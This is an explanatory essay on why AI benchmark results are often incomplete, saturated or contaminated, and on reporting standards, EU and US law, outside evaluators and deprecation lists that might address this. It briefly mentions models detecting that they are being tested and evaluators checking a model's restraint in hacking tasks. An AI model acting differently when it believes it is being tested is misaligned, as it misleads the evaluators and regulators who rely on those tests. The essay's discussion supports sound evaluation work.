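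In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and sorted their complaints into nine groups. The reviewers, who work at the European Commission's research centre but do not speak for the Commission, conclude that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as models. They found the publications by following citations from well-known critical papers, so their review cannot show how common each problem is.

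For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other party's score to check it against.

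Developers' own records were the least complete. For the 180 combinations that both a developer and an outside tester had reported, the team found none of the basic settings in the developers' records and an average of 16.6% in the outside testers'. Some of the missing settings may appear in system card text that the database did not capture, but someone comparing scores on a public website would not see them.

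### Standard reports

Several groups have proposed formats that would fill these gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluation reports explain the scope and method of the tests, who the auditors were, how they were paid, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Reports would also give "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which the findings no longer apply.

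The examples given of such conditions are further training of the model, changes to other parts of the system, and use in a new setting. A reader would learn when the tested system has changed too much for the findings to apply, but not necessarily when the test has become too easy. The report could cover this too by giving the benchmark's estimated ceiling, the scores of other leading models, and the score at which the developer will stop citing the benchmark.

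*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more detailed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge a report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports on leading models from spring 2025. Those reports predate the standard, so any gaps in them don't show that developers ignored it.

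Details matter a great deal on these tests. A good reporting standard would make it routine to correct scores for refusals, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's biology scores.

The US standards agency NIST has written broader guidance (AI 800-2) on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared.

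In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the EU built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Under this guidance for outside evaluators, those who test leading models should pay special attention to saturation and consider whether the training data contained the test questions. It sets no threshold for how close the top scores must be before a test is saturated.

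The guidance also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another, typically 20 to 30% of the questions. This prevents overfitting but makes the score less precise. For a model that solves 80% of 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, but it rises to 3.6 points if the evaluator reports the score on only a quarter of them. The guidance adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage.

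It mainly covers capability tests and excludes propensity tests, so it would give an evaluator little help with a refusal test on which every model scores 99%.

### Benchmarks in European law

Weak tests matter more when laws depend on them, and the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and benchmarks are one way to establish this. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users.

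A saturated benchmark would put too many models in this category. Sarvam-105B, for example, would count among the most advanced models if judged by MATH-500 alone. A company can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk, which gives it a reason to cite tests on which the model does badly. The computing threshold limits both problems because a regulator can apply it without any benchmark.

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to make the model misbehave. It names no benchmarks. A developer that relied on a test with known faults would presumably struggle to claim that its methods were state of the art, but the Act does not forbid publishing the score.

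The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets developers show that they comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that nothing in the test, such as a faulty grader or leaked answers, distorts the result. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, which is doubtful if the model detects that it is being tested.

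A saturated test could meet all three requirements. If a model correctly answers every question on a sound biology test, the score is accurate, anyone can reproduce it, and it may predict performance on similar questions. But the score doesn't show how much more the model could do. The Code would handle outdated tests better if it also required developers to show that a test can still detect the level of capability that worries them.

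Under the Code, developers should also have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers send the full results to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary at most. This protects sensitive details, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking whether a test was out of date.

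Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information. These powers are two months old, so it is unclear how the AI Office will treat a saturated or contaminated test.

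Eriksson and colleagues point to further provisions under which benchmarks should help measure the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These provisions do not apply yet.

### A public list of deprecated benchmarks

None of these European rules lists benchmarks that developers should stop using. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the AI Office publish a list of deprecated benchmarks, beginning with tests of dangerous capabilities. The office would regularly review common tests by reading system cards and published criticism, consulting experts or testing models itself. Each listed benchmark would get the same kind of deprecation report that its makers would otherwise publish. Companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their documents by a deadline.

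The makers of a listed benchmark could appeal and propose repairing the test instead of withdrawing it. They would have a named contact and a timetable for a decision, and a board of independent experts would review disputes. In one imagined case, a safety institute urgently deprecates a university group's test of chemical synthesis. The group appeals and adds the data and new compounds the institute asks for, and the institute then directs users to the repaired version.

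San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that authorities could block access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks. This seems too strict, since saturated refusal tests are still useful for catching regressions. Authorities could instead refuse to accept a deprecated test as evidence that a developer meets a legal requirement.

The legal basis for the list is also uncertain. San Joaquin and colleagues cite Article 51, which lets the Commission add benchmarks for classifying models, and Article 15, which concerns high-risk systems. Neither clearly lets the AI Office ban a benchmark. The Office could still publish the list as guidance on what counts as state of the art under Article 55.

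No government appears to publish such a list. *Evaluation Cards* has a field that shows whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or replaced, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. The empty field is weak evidence that nobody tracks retirements, because it is new and filled in voluntarily. Private organisations publish some of this information. For example, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". But these organisations cover only the tests they happen to examine, and benchmark makers have no formal right to appeal their judgements.

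### American laws and promises

In the United States, the rules that come closest to benchmark claims are state laws on frontier developers and consumer-protection law.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Does it reach benchmark claims? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if they concern catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly if they concern severe risks |
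| Illinois's frontier AI law | Requires audits from 2028 | Indirectly, if auditors examine the tests |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Not in a way that courts can enforce |
| Consumer-protection law | In force | Yes, if they mislead buyers |

California requires the largest frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A developer could break the law by citing a low score on a biology test as proof that its model lacks dangerous knowledge when it knows the score came from refusals. Reporting an inflated score on a coding benchmark would probably not break it. The law also protects statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so it applies more easily to deliberate deception than to honest reliance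 on a saturated test.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could do a lot of good by asking whether a company's safety tests still work, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Consumer-protection law is older and applies to companies of any size. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had developed the underlying model for academic writing, and that testing on general text put the accuracy at 53%. A score from one kind of text had misled customers who wanted to check other kinds. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order that bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

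In 2024, Texas settled a similar case with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised that the software produced fewer than one severe "hallucination", or invented statement, per 100,000 summaries. The state's attorney general thought this figure was probably inaccurate, but the company denied wrongdoing. To support such a claim at the usual 95% confidence level, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

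The Texas settlement comes closest to a disclosure rule for benchmarks, but it binds only one company, Pieces. If Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark for its AI products, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Neither case involved a correct score on an outdated test, which would be harder to challenge. If a developer truthfully advertises 99% on a saturated benchmark, a regulator would have to show that buyers drew a false conclusion from the score.

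### Outside evaluators

Disclosure rules work better if someone can repeat the tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and coordinates government tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). NIST also says an agreement with the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing will bring evaluation into procurement. This could have more effect than voluntary guidance, because a large customer can reject an outdated score.

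NIST has also started a testing programme in which developers do not see the test data in advance, initially for models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that this should make the results more rigorous than those of ordinary public benchmarks. Hiding the data prevents leaks, but the tests can still become saturated.

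Better statistics would help in interpreting small gaps between models' scores. NIST demonstrated a method for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores, using 22 leading models and three existing benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

Government institutes can also find problems that a developer's own tests miss, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested Astra's restraint in hacking tasks. This is a good reason to have more than one tester, even when the first is competent and honest.

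However, evaluation reports need to show that the auditors were independent. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation, with a maximum of 2 points per topic. The average score for describing how auditors were selected and paid was 0.15. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute scored zero on that topic. The grades measure only disclosure, so they are not evidence of bias, but a reader could not have ruled out bias from those reports.

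Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. Apollo had too little time with Astra to draw firm conclusions from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company could check what published scores don't show, such as how many versions of a model the developer tried and which poor results it left out. How much this helps will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. If the company controls both the tests and what is published, the evaluators' presence could also give false assurance.

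Developers who lead a benchmark's ranking are not the only people with incentives to keep a flattering test. San Joaquin and colleagues note that a benchmark's makers may want to protect their earlier work, their reputation and the software they built around it. Developers also invest in particular tests. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI. An outside evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model may hesitate to call that developer's favourite test worthless.

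Preregistration would weaken these incentives. Before testing a model, the developer or evaluator would record which benchmarks it will use and when it will stop relying on them. Readers would then notice if it dropped a test because of an embarrassing result or kept a saturated one because the score looks good. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls preregistration best practice, but the records in *Evaluation Cards* contain no links to preregistered plans. Such plans may exist elsewhere, since the database is incomplete.

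### Objections to stricter rules

A statute that set a passing score on a named benchmark could write a bad test into law and make it harder to replace. The AI Act avoids this by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art, and it lets the Commission update the benchmarks used for classification. As a result, a company can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept its tests. Guidance that expires unless the regulator renews it would give companies some certainty without keeping an old test in use indefinitely.

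A public list of deprecated benchmarks could also be slow or biased. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months, so a list updated once a year would often be wrong. Large developers could lobby to remove tests they do badly on, and they have the staff to produce long technical complaints. Published evidence and appeals would reduce this risk, especially if a team without a competing model had to confirm the faults. Regulators could deprecate a test before they have found a replacement, because showing that an answer key is wrong is easier than predicting which new benchmark will last.

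Developers can safely publish most of what a reader needs: the benchmark's version, its estimated ceiling, the number of attempts, the settings, and how they counted refusals. Publishing questions, answers and detailed grading rules does help people train for the test, and on biology tests it could also help someone cause harm. Developers can share the questions with a few trusted evaluators instead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details with outside organisations such as government institutes.

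A more practical objection is the work involved. *Evaluation Cards* argues that checklists duplicate work and that developers have rarely adopted them, so it collects information automatically from existing sources. But automation can't recover a setting that nobody published, and a small university group may lack the staff to maintain a benchmark. It would make sense to ask the most of developers who use a score to justify releasing a potentially dangerous model, since they already have the information and their mistakes would have the most serious consequences.
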